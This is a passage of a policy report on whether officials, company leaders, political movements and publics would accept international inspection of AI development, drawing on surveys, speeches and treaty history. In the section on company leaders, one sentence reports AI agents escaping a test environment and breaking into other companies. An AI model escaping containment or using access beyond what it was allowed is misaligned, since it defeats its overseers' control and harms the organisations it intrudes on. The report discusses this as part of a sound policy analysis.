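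Respondents predicted how coherent AI governance would be in 2035. The low end of the scale meant that every major country runs its own competing system, and the high end meant that all major countries follow common rules with some means of enforcement. More than 80% chose the lower half, and the median answer was 29 out of 100. This forecast doesn't show opposition to international inspectors, since people who strongly want them could also make it.

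More than 70% of respondents thought that a binding treaty or a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent than they had forecast. The shorter *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* reports that 70% called an accident the most likely trigger for change, which overstates the full results. The largest group expected any binding multilateral agreement to start with a deal between the United States and China. If they are right, the first inspectors might work for the two governments rather than an international agency, and opinion about the UN would matter less than each country's opinion of the other.

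The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, asked more directly about international control. Its *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports an online panel on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the project defined as AI that can solve new problems about as well as humans or better. The panel ran from mid-November to the end of December 2023. The project's branches and contacts invited AI specialists, politicians, lawyers, diplomats, futurists and ethicists. Of the 338 people from 65 countries who signed in, 229 answered at least one question. The panel was a real-time Delphi, in which participants read each other's comments and can revise their answers until the deadline, so the answers are not independent as they would be in a poll.

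Participants rated how effective several systems would be. One was a UN agency for AGI that would share some of its work with existing UN bodies and the World Trade Organization. Another would put all the most powerful AI chips in a limited number of internationally supervised computing centres, with a treaty giving every member equal access to them.

| Expected effectiveness | UN agency (184 answers) | Chips under international supervision (180 answers) |
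|---|---|---|
| Very high | 14% | 14% |
| High | 33% | 28% |
| 50/50 | 29% | 23% |
| Low | 18% | 23% |
| Very low | 7% | 13% |

Of the panel, 47% expected the UN agency to be effective and 42% expected supervised chips to be. The panel was lukewarm about all the options. The most popular, a partnership of governments, companies and other groups aided by specialised AI tools, got 51%. Letting AGI emerge from many developers with no owner got 45%, about as much as the UN agency.

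The chip proposal is more intrusive than inspection because a country would lose control of its chips. It also offers equal access, which could appeal to participants from countries with few chips of their own. Neither percentage shows how many people would accept the arrangement, because a participant could want a UN agency but expect the great powers to ignore it.

Some of their comments do concern inspection. One participant pointed out that earlier arms control covered things people could physically inspect, and that AGI would be much harder to inspect. Another agreed with most of the suggested rules but opposed unscheduled inspections, because companies would want to protect their competitive edge, and proposed checking only what a system produces. The Millennium Project nevertheless recommends unscheduled inspections by "authorized third parties". It lists them among the duties of national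 governments, while the UN agency would certify each country's licensing procedures, so the inspectors need not be foreign.

Two older surveys asked AI specialists about institutions. In 2023 the news outlet Axios, the polling firm Generation Lab and Syracuse University asked more than 200 computer science professors at American universities how the country should regulate AI. The trade site CoinGeek reports that 22% chose a global organisation or treaty, while a new AI agency was the most popular answer. According to Generation Lab's *AI Expert Survey*, the firm draws its samples from its own database of American scholars rather than from volunteers, which makes this sample better than the two above, though it is small. Some of the other 78% may also have supported a treaty but preferred another option.

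*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. The researchers trusted international organisations such as the UN and the European Union to shape AI in the public interest more than the American public did. The public rated the US military among the most trustworthy institutions, while the researchers put relatively little trust in the militaries of the countries where they worked. Part of that difference may come from where respondents lived, because many of the researchers were outside the United States.

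### American officials and legislators

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 people in the United States who have worked on national security, and 61% said the country should pursue arms control agreements on weapons that use AI. Another 10% were opposed and 17% were uncertain. Most of the rest gave qualified support, and some doubted that anyone could enforce such agreements. The Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that ran the survey, says that 47% of respondents had experience in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department and 17% in Congress. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, was the think tank's partner and funded the survey. People who share its concern about AI may have been more willing to answer the survey's more than 70 questions.

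Only 44% of the same respondents rated international coordination as effective in preventing an AI catastrophe, the lowest figure for any measure in the survey. About three quarters rated testing models as effective. If the percentages for arms control and international coordination cover the same people, at least 17% wanted arms control agreements but did not rate international coordination as effective. They may have seen weapons as an easier subject for a treaty than AI in general, or considered a weak agreement better than none.

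No published survey appears to have asked members of Congress about international oversight of AI. The closest is a poll of the aides who draft their legislation. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of aides wanted a combination of federal and state rules, but that question was about who regulates AI within the United States.

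Bills in Congress give a little more evidence. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals as of early December 2026, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It has one Republican backer so far, and none of the three is law. The draft shows that some legislators would accept inspectors who answer to Washington, but they could still refuse any others. Some might prefer a strong American regulator because it would make foreign ones seem unnecessary. However, a country whose officials already know what is in its data centres would find it easier to report to an international agency, and Belfield expects an "IAEA for AI" to develop this way.

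White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said at the UN Security Council in September 2026 that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with a new global governance structure, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He instead offered allies a share in the benefits of American technology.

Autonomous weapons allow a more direct comparison with public opinion, because pollsters and diplomats have considered nearly the same proposal. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to give experts two years to draft international rules for such weapons. The United States had wanted a five-year process leading to a nonbinding agreement, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). But in August 2025 the Program for Public Consultation had found that a bipartisan majority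 of Americans favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, even if UN inspectors checked American weapons.

The American position at Geneva was therefore weaker than what most voters say they want. It was probably also weaker than what most of the national security professionals want, though "arms control agreements" can include nonbinding ones. Officials may still have had good reasons for it. Poll respondents did not have to consider whether Russia, which also resists binding rules, would comply.

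### Other governments and parliaments

Several governments have endorsed the idea of checking compliance. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports a September 2026 statement by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission. They called for mandatory testing before companies release advanced models, with enough access for outside experts to assess the risks. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI crosses agreed thresholds. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore.

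The statement made only a cautious commitment to "consider" a body that verifies compliance, and it did not specify inspectors. The signatories also have relatively little to inspect, because the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Similarly, in the seven-country experiment, the public preferred international rules everywhere except in China and the United States.

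A government that did not sign was not necessarily opposed. France convened the Security Council meeting, and its foreign minister said there that the international community must regulate AI as it had regulated the atom. Britain's prime minister wants to broker a global agreement when his country leads the G20 in 2027. Both governments might accept inspection under an agreement they helped write, but neither has said so.

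British parliamentarians have mostly discussed regulation in general. ControlAI, the campaign group that commissioned the YouGov polls on superintelligence, began approaching them in December 2024. By May 2026 it reported that 125 of them, from several parties, had signed a statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. That is fewer than one in ten of the roughly 1,400 members of both houses. Nobody knows how many of the others disagreed and how many had never read the statement. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, one peer urged the government to seek an international agreement on AI (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The peer argued that states had reached such agreements in equally turbulent times, citing a 1980s nuclear treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention brought international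 inspectors into its members' chemical plants, so a legislator who takes it as a model has at least a precedent for inspection in mind.

### What company leaders have asked for since 2023

Some company leaders discussed inspection before most politicians did. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably eventually need something like the IAEA for the most advanced AI projects, with authority to inspect systems and require audits. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told The Guardian later that year that a body like the IAEA might one day audit AI.

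By the summer of 2026 they had become more worried about the pace of AI development. On 4 June Anthropic argued that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. This is reciprocity applied to companies. Anthropic lists what a credible pause would require:

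- Several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions.
- Each would need to verify that the others had really stopped.
- The agreement would have to settle what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides disputes.

Anthropic regards verification as especially difficult because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo. It cites the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles as evidence that verification is possible, but adds that such verification systems took decades to build and that AI developers do not have that much time.

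Critics wanted more detail, and Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that the company gave few specifics. The promise also requires nothing of Anthropic until someone builds a way to verify a pause. It would be more convincing if the company said what it would let inspectors see and whether they could come from abroad.

OpenAI followed within days, when Altman and Pachocki (2026) said in *Built for broad benefit* that there should ultimately be an international organisation that could help the world take coordinated action, including slowing frontier development when necessary. Unlike OpenAI's 2023 proposal, this one did not mention inspections. In July Altman called for a forum that would set standards, analyse risks and share AI with countries and companies that follow its rules. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for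 US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) names the IAEA as one of his models for the forum, along with aviation and finance, and calls enforcement the open question.

Employees then asked for verification in a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The letter had 1,324 signatories, according to the programmer and blogger Willison. Fortune (2026) reports that they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to the technology site Notebookcheck, the letter called for a way to slow down that countries could verify, rather than an immediate stop to work. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter as companies.

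The signatories argued that no company could risk slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) links the change of mood to events that summer, especially a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into at least two other companies. Altman said that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials. Signing was voluntary, so the letter does not show what a typical employee thinks.

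In 2023 these leaders expected to need an international authority eventually, and now they are asking governments to prepare for a slowdown. OpenAI says it will argue for international approaches to deciding when development should stop. But the institutions they describe have become more American. Altman's forum would be "US-led". Hassabis proposed a watchdog that the industry would fund and the US government would oversee, according to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that in December Amodei suggested independent audits, evaluators embedded in companies, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to develop the next one. Those evaluators could do much of what an international inspector would do, but Amodei also wanted the government to have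 the power to block training, which suggests a national system.

This may reflect a realistic view of what Washington would accept. An American-led body would also be easier to defend to voters who distrust the UN, but harder to defend in China, where most people already believe that the United States is trying to contain their country.

Company leaders also have their own interests. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's December plan regulatory capture, meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. A verified slowdown could preserve the lead of whoever is ahead when it begins. But inspection would also expose a company's most valuable secrets to outsiders, which suggests that keeping rivals away is not the only aim. None of these leaders appears to have promised to admit foreign inspectors.

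### Why elites and the public might differ

Political scientists have studied gaps between elite and public opinion for decades, though not on AI inspection. In *Citizens, Elites, and the Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte, Jonas Tallberg and Soetkin Verhaegen compared elites with the general public in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States. They defined elites as people in leading positions in politics, government, business, the media, research and civil society. Elites generally had more confidence than the public in international organisations such as the UN and the World Health Organization. The researchers attribute the gap to differences in social status, political values, attachment to one's country or to the world, and trust in domestic institutions.

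That evidence suggests elites would accept a UN inspectorate more readily than voters would. The machine learning researchers who trusted the UN fit this pattern, but the well-paid professionals in the seven-country experiment do not, perhaps because the experiment described international rules without an organisation for them to trust.

A difference between two groups need not mean that holding power or having expertise changes people's minds. Suppose that 60% of graduates and 40% of everyone else support an inspection treaty, whatever their jobs. If 90% of legislators and 35% of the public are graduates, support would be

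legislators: 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58%

public: 0.35 × 60 + 0.65 × 40 = 47%

The 11-point gap in this invented example comes entirely from who the legislators are. Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) found that many real gaps are similar. Kertzer combined 162 comparisons from experiments run on both elites and ordinary citizens, and analysed 43 years of American surveys on foreign policy. The two groups responded to the experiments more similarly than political scientists tend to assume, and many of the differences in their foreign policy attitudes came from the make-up of the groups rather than from elites' expertise. Public polls on AI are therefore a somewhat better guide to elite opinion than they look, provided that one compares officials with voters of similar education and party.

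Neither party nor education appears to explain the American position at Geneva. The administration is Republican, but three quarters of Republicans in the 2025 survey favoured a binding treaty with UN inspection. Education could account for the gap between the government and the public only if college graduates strongly opposed such a treaty, and nothing in the polling suggests that they do.

Another possibility is that officials do not know what voters think. For *Misreading the Public* (1999), Steven Kull and I. M. Destler interviewed more than 80 people who worked on or around US foreign policy, including members of Congress, their staff, officials and journalists. Most of them believed that Americans wanted to withdraw from the world and disliked the UN, but polls at the time found that majorities supported the UN and US participation in its peacekeeping. Kull and Destler concluded that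 policymakers rarely looked for evidence about the public as a whole, and often mistook a vocal minority, or Congress and the press, for the majority.

Legislators could easily make the same mistake about AI inspectors, because opponents of the UN are more likely to write to a senator than people who mildly approve of a treaty. Kull now directs the programme that found 77% support for such a treaty, but no survey appears to have asked legislators to guess that number. They might well guess too low. But politicians also have to consider what voters will believe once a campaign against the treaty has begun, so a senator who expects trouble over foreign inspectors may know about the current support but doubt that it would last.

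## Which political movements oppose international oversight on grounds of sovereignty?

American conservatives have campaigned against international agreements since the early 1950s, arguing that treaties let foreigners make rules for people inside the United States. They have seldom needed a majority, because just over a third of the Senate can block a treaty. The Trump administration now applies the same argument to AI. Part of the populist right thinks the administration badly underrates the danger, but none of that group's leaders appears to have endorsed a treaty with inspectors. Poorer countries tend to object more to rules that powerful countries write and then escape than to outside rules in general.

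### Seventy years of campaigns against treaties

The first big campaign concerned the effect of treaties on American law. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a law protecting migratory birds because it carried out a treaty, although lower courts had struck down an earlier law not based on a treaty. Frank Holman, a Seattle lawyer who became president of the American Bar Association in 1947, concluded that a president and Senate could use treaties to take powers the Constitution denied them. He warned that under the Genocide Convention a white motorist who struck and killed a black child might face trial in The Hague. President Eisenhower's attorney general called the warning outlandish, but it alarmed Southern senators who feared that treaties would bring in civil rights laws.

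Senator John Bricker of Ohio proposed a constitutional amendment to limit treaties. Its best-known version would have barred treaties from conflicting with the Constitution and kept them from taking effect as domestic law until Congress passed separate legislation. Eisenhower fought the amendment, and in 1954 a version fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the Senate. Bricker's supporters still got part of what they wanted. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled in *Reid v. Covert* that an agreement with a foreign power cannot set aside the Bill of Rights. The United States did not ratify the Genocide Convention until 1988.

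Robert Welch founded the John Birch Society in 1958 and soon launched a campaign to get the United States out of the United Nations, which he thought communists were using to build a world government. Members put up billboards and gathered signatures. William F. Buckley and other leading conservatives disowned Welch in the early 1960s, but the society survived and kept the idea of leaving the UN alive among activists. Its magazine still judges presidents by whether they support leaving. In *Trump Denounces UN at Annual Address, but Claims It Has “Great Potential”*, Rykowski (2026) observes that Trump both supports and opposes the UN.

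Jesse Helms of North Carolina had more influence because he held office. As chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee from 1995 to 2001, he could keep a treaty from reaching a vote. In January 2000 he warned the Security Council that a UN that claimed authority over Americans without their consent would eventually drive the United States to withdraw. But he was willing to bargain. He and the Democratic senator Joe Biden wrote a law that released overdue American payments in return for reforms, and the UN then cut the American share of its regular budget from 25% to 22%.

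Agenda 21, a plan for sustainable development that 178 governments adopted in 1992, was not legally binding. The John Birch Society, Tea Party groups and a property rights organisation called the American Policy Center nevertheless told Americans that the UN meant to abolish private property and crowd people into cities. In 2012 the Republican National Committee condemned the plan, and Alabama passed a law against carrying it out. Making an AI agreement non-binding would therefore not necessarily protect it from a sovereignty campaign.

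On 4 December 2012 the US Senate voted 61 to 38 for the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, five votes short of the two thirds needed for ratification. All 38 votes against came from Republicans, while eight Republicans voted in favour. The convention borrowed heavily from American law, and the Obama administration said that joining would require no new legislation. Bob Dole, a disabled veteran and former Republican leader of the Senate, came to the chamber to support it. The most active opponents were home-schooling families, organised by the Home School Legal Defense Association. Its chairman, Michael Farris, warned that UN officials could overrule parents' decisions about a disabled child's education, although the convention's committee of experts can only make recommendations.

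A treaty that lets foreign inspectors into American data centres would give its opponents more persuasive arguments than Farris had against the disability convention. But that convention offered most Americans nothing new, so few voters had a reason to fight for it, whereas an AI treaty would at least promise to restrain China.

Opponents of the World Health Organization (WHO) have achieved the most. While governments were negotiating a pandemic agreement, the Sovereignty Coalition, an activist group, argued that it would give the WHO the power to impose lockdowns and vaccinations. All 49 Republican senators urged President Biden in 2024 to reject the agreement. The final text, which the WHO's members adopted in May 2025, expressly denies the organisation any such power. But Trump had already ordered the United States to leave the WHO, and the withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

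Holman, Farris and the Sovereignty Coalition all warned of powers that the agreements did not contain. Supporters could respond by quoting the text, though this did not always work. An agreement on AI inspections would contain much of what its opponents warned of, because its inspection clause would be meant to give inspectors the right to enter American facilities.

### The Trump administration's case

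In September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The United Nations transcript shows that he recommended relying instead on "the independence and sovereignty of nations". CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes the United States as the only country to push back at that week's meetings, and finds scepticism even about voluntary agreements.

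The administration does not oppose all verification. In the same week, Trump proposed an "AI verification system" for the Biological Weapons Convention, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. The system would use AI to check compliance with a ban on biological weapons, not inspect AI itself. But the proposal suggests that the administration objects more to what is being regulated and who would regulate it than to the principle of checking on states.

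Kratsios gave a fuller version of the argument in New Delhi in February 2026, saying in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that international efforts were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". This argument counts against both weak and strong international bodies. It leaves out agreements that are useful and require only concessions a country is willing to make, which is how governments usually describe the treaties they sign.

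Kratsios also argued in the speech that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He added that centralising control in the name of safety makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny. This second argument deserves to be taken seriously, since an agency that knew the location of every large cluster of chips, and could order any of them to stop, would give great power to whoever took control of it. The risk depends largely on whether inspectors can only report what they find or can also control the machines.

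Kratsios also wanted other countries to keep their sovereignty. He defined "real AI sovereignty" as owning and using the best technology for the benefit of one's own people, and offered American chips and models as the way to get it. In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg made a similar offer under the name "innovation sovereignty", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Both speeches were partly sales pitches, and a country that runs its hospitals on American models may have reason to doubt how sovereign it is.

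By the autumn Washington was also trying to stop other governments from acting. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said the United States would press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. In a speech to the General Assembly in September 2026, Trump attacked a "globalist scheme" and tied AI to an older conservative dispute. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes him as saying that people who had warned about global warming "are now saying that AI is going to kill us all". He promised domestic supervision instead, with the United States watching AI closely through its Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

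The day after that speech, Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) discusses this statement alongside the narrow deal on AI incidents that the United States made with China that week. Mutual inspection by American and Chinese officials would fall between such a deal and global governance, and the administration has not stated a position on it.

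Some conservatives outside the White House make the same case. Paul Steidler of the Lexington Institute, a think tank, praised Kratsios in 2025 for making clear that the UN would not dictate American AI policy. In *Kratsios On AI*, Steidler stresses that the United States is driving the technology, which implies that the leading country does not need to take instructions. That argument gets weaker if China catches up. It also does little to reassure Americans who worry about what their own companies are building.

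The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 raised the concern that Chinese companies had influenced the international standards bodies in which countries discuss AI. Senator Ted Cruz has also raised suspicions of foreign influence from allied countries. In November 2024 he asked the Justice Department to look into whether GovAI, a British research centre, should have registered as a foreign agent because of its work on American AI policy. Inspectors from an international agency would likely face similar suspicion.

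### Populists who fear the companies more

Trump has called the idea that AI threatens human existence a "hoax". But more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they take the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026) summarises a Politico report that Senator Josh Hawley's populist campaign against AI has exposed a split among Trump's supporters.

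Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, is the best-known member of the second camp. In October 2025 he and the broadcaster Glenn Beck joined scientists in calling for a halt to the development of superintelligence (Modern Diplomacy, *Bannon, Tech Icons Join Call to Halt Superintelligent AI Development*, 2025). In 2012 Beck had published *Agenda 21*, a novel set in an America where the UN's plan has abolished private property, but by 2025 he was willing to support a ban that would be hard to make effective without some agreement between countries.

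The alliance has since grown. In March 2026 Bannon joined progressives, labour unions and faith groups in a declaration of 34 principles, which AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) describes as a pushback against Silicon Valley. In September, according to Curi's *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (2026), Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders took part in the same AI summit in Washington. Barrett's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (2026) reports that both men think that unchecked AI is dangerous and that Washington is moving too slowly.

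Nobody appears to have got a clear answer from populists such as Bannon and Hawley on whether they accept treaties. The 2025 statement called for a prohibition without settling who would enforce it. AFP lists the five themes of the 2026 declaration as human control, concentrated power, human experience, liberty and corporate accountability, and none of them requires an international body. A person could therefore sign both documents and expect Congress alone to act on them.

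Hawley's record gives some reason to doubt that he would support international inspection. In 2020 he proposed that the United States leave the World Trade Organization, and in January 2025 he introduced a bill to cut American ties with China in AI, including trade and joint research. He is unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors, and seems to prefer denying China the means to build AI.

Some populists who oppose international oversight may eventually move towards accepting an agreement. If they believe that superintelligence would be a catastrophe wherever it is built, an American ban is not enough, and export controls only slow China down. They would then have to choose between trusting China, attacking its data centres and inspecting them, and inspection might look like the least bad option. Other populists reject the claim that an American ban is not enough, arguing that only American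 companies are close enough to building superintelligence to matter.

Earlier sovereignty campaigns defended things their supporters loved, such as the family home, the local school and the right to make decisions about their own children. AI inspectors would instead visit buildings owned by some of the world's largest companies, which Bannon's audience dislikes. Few populists will defend OpenAI's privacy, so opponents of a treaty would probably talk about the Constitution and Chinese spies. But people who dislike a company may still not want foreigners to investigate it, and populists already have an alternative in American regulators.

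### Nationalist parties in Europe

In a 2025 survey of 25 countries, reported in Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, supporters of some nationalist parties in Europe were less likely than other people to trust the European Union (EU) to regulate AI. The gap was clearest in Germany, where 43% of people with a favourable opinion of the Alternative for Germany party (AfD) trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 78% of everyone else.

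A gap of 35 points is large, but 43% is not especially low. It matches the share of Americans who trusted the EU on AI and is slightly higher than the share in Greece and Italy, where about four in ten adults did. An Italian with no nationalist sympathies may therefore be about as doubtful as a German who likes the AfD. Across all 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU and 34% did not.

Pew also found that supporters of right-wing populist parties were generally more likely than other Europeans to trust the United States to regulate AI. This was true of supporters of the AfD, National Rally in France, Reform UK, Vox in Spain and Law and Justice in Poland, among others. Their answers probably reflect sympathy with Trump's government and dislike of the EU. If they objected to all foreign authority, they should trust the United States even less than the EU, since all but the British can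 vote in European Parliament elections. Their support for a treaty could therefore depend on whether it looked American or European, and might change with the next American election.

None of this measures whether people would consent to inspection. People can trust a regulator to write sensible rules but not want its staff in their country's data centres, or distrust it but tolerate its visits, as most people do with tax inspectors. Pew asked about trust to regulate AI "effectively", which mixes views of a regulator's competence with views of its legitimacy. Some Europeans may have said no because they thought the EU was too weak.

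Most EU countries have long accepted outside inspectors in some industries. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear community, have checked civilian nuclear material in member states for more than sixty years, and EU competition officials can search company offices for evidence of price fixing. The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose AI models to evaluate them. European nationalists complain about many things the EU does, but they have hardly ever complained about the nuclear inspectors. People may stop noticing inspectors who do a dull job within a system their country joined decades ago, an advantage that a new agency with Chinese and American staff would lack at first.

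### Rules that bind the weak

India never joined the NPT, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Indian leaders objected that the treaty was discriminatory because it exempts five nuclear powers from the restrictions and inspections it imposes on everyone else. After India's nuclear tests in 1998, the diplomat and politician Jaswant Singh described it as nuclear apartheid. India later accepted some inspection on terms it had negotiated, opening 14 of its 22 power reactors to the IAEA under its nuclear agreement with the United States.

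Brazil joined the NPT but refuses to sign the Additional Protocol, the agreement that gives the IAEA wider access. In 2004 it hid the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant behind panels, saying it needed to protect trade secrets. Brazil and the IAEA then agreed on a way for inspectors to check the uranium without seeing the whole machines. Under its 2008 national defence strategy, Brazil would make further concessions only if the nuclear powers made progress towards disarmament.

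Neither government appears to have taken a public position on foreign inspectors in AI data centres, so their nuclear record is only a guide to what they might say. They could see a cap on training as much like the NPT. If a treaty stopped everyone at today's level, the United States and China would keep the best models and the largest stocks of chips, while latecomers would have to prove they were not catching up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty sets a low threshold for monitoring chips, so it would bring inspectors to countries that have never trained a leading model.

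Delegates made several versions of the complaint in the 2025 Security Council debate. According to the United Nations transcript, Algeria's foreign minister named sovereignty as the first concern that global AI governance must address, and pointed out that Africa has 18% of the world's people but about 1% of its capacity to store and process data. Pakistan's defence minister said that AI must not become a tool of coercion or technological monopoly. Sierra Leone's foreign minister wanted a global framework because a few countries and companies hold so much power. Russia's delegate objected that Western states have too many seats on the Security Council, which is a reason to distrust any inspectorate that reports to the Council.

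These governments were mostly asking for more international governance, as long as they had a say in it. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, called for AI regulation at the General Assembly in 2026, shortly before Trump rejected it. That fits Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that Brazilians and Indians prefer international rules to national ones. Washington's objection is therefore close to the opposite of theirs, although both sides use the word "sovereignty".

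China argues for AI sovereignty in the language of weaker countries. Tao and Sun (2026), in *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN*, present its July 2026 proposals in the state-run Global Times as a defence against countries that would use technology to control others. This framing is convenient for a country with more computing power than almost any other, and it might help Beijing resist inspection without appearing to side with Washington.

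In theory, AI inspectors could easily answer the charge of inequality. Most of the world's advanced chips are in the United States and China, so inspectors who went where the chips are would spend most of their time there. Equal enforcement would be harder. If the agency caught either country cheating and referred the case to the Security Council, that country could veto any punishment, unlike Brazil, which has no veto. A treaty could bypass the Security Council, but no other body could easily punish a superpower either.

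### Objections that would survive a fair debate

Reasonable people could hold four objections after reading a treaty carefully. Exaggerated claims about world government, which are easy to dismiss, distract from these objections. Supporters have only a partial reply to each objection.

One objection to international oversight is that voters cannot remove the head of an international agency as they can a legislator who writes a bad safety law. The usual reply is that states consent to the oversight, since each state decides for itself whether to join, the treaty limits what inspectors may do, and a withdrawal clause lets the state leave. Dario Amodei suggested to the Security Council that countries begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). Starting this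 way would also limit how much authority states grant at first.

Consent is less reassuring for AI than for most subjects because the rules would have to keep changing. As algorithms improve, developers can build an equally dangerous model with less computation, so a fixed cap on training gradually stops working. Either the agency lowers the cap, in which case it is making law, or every legislature must agree each time, which could take years. A treaty that is easier for the United States to leave also gives it less assurance that China will stay. Members of the NPT can leave on three months' notice, which is enough time for a large training run. North Korea announced its departure in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

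American law addresses the objection about searches better than opponents of treaties usually admit. Under *Reid v. Covert*, no treaty can override the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant when an owner refuses to admit them, but that a judge can issue one based on a neutral inspection plan, without evidence of a crime. In 1998, Congress adopted a similar system of consent or warrants for international inspections of American plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Congress could do the same for data centres, and would hardly need *Missouri v. Holland* to justify it, because it can already regulate businesses that operate across state lines.

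A judge can refuse or narrow a warrant, however, and an operator with an unreported training run may move the work elsewhere before the judge decides. The 1998 law also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Provisions like these make a treaty easier for Americans to accept, but any other member can demand the same exemptions, and Chinese courts are unlikely to overrule Beijing about where inspectors may go.

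The objection that inspectors might spy has a precedent. In the 1990s American intelligence used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government, as American newspapers revealed in 1999. China could cite that case, and Americans could cite Chinese theft of trade secrets. To guard against spying, the host can reject individual inspectors, cover equipment unrelated to the treaty, and limit visitors to tools that both sides have examined. Ideally a device would report only whether a training run exceeded the cap.

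Such precautions work better for missiles than for AI models. An inspector who copies a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) has the model itself, whereas one who examines a missile would still have to build it. Covers can hide violations as well as secrets, and someone has to decide which equipment is irrelevant. The chip-based methods would expose the least, but until they become hard to evade, countries in a treaty have to give up some secrecy to gain some confidence that others are complying.

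The last objection is that open societies will comply while closed ones cheat. An American company that broke the rules would have to keep its employees, reporters and rivals from finding out, whereas the Chinese government can silence all three. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Reciprocal inspection is a better reply to this objection than it first appears. More information already leaks out of the United States, so equal inspections should reveal more new information about China than about the United States.

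Some invented figures show the strength and the limit of this reply. Suppose that without inspectors, 60% of violations in the United States and 10% of those in China would come to light. Inspectors would then find some share of the rest.

| | Exposed in the US | Exposed in China | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspectors | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| Inspectors find half of hidden violations in both countries | 80% | 55% | 25 points |
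| Inspectors find half in the US but, because of obstruction, a fifth in China | 80% | 28% | 52 points |

If inspectors get equally good access in both countries, inspection halves the American disadvantage. If Chinese officials delay visits and coach the staff, the disadvantage grows slightly, although China is still almost three times as likely to be caught as it was without inspectors. An American who mainly wants to know what China is doing should accept those terms, but one who cannot accept being watched more closely than a rival would reject them.

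## Did the public accept arms inspectors during the Cold War?

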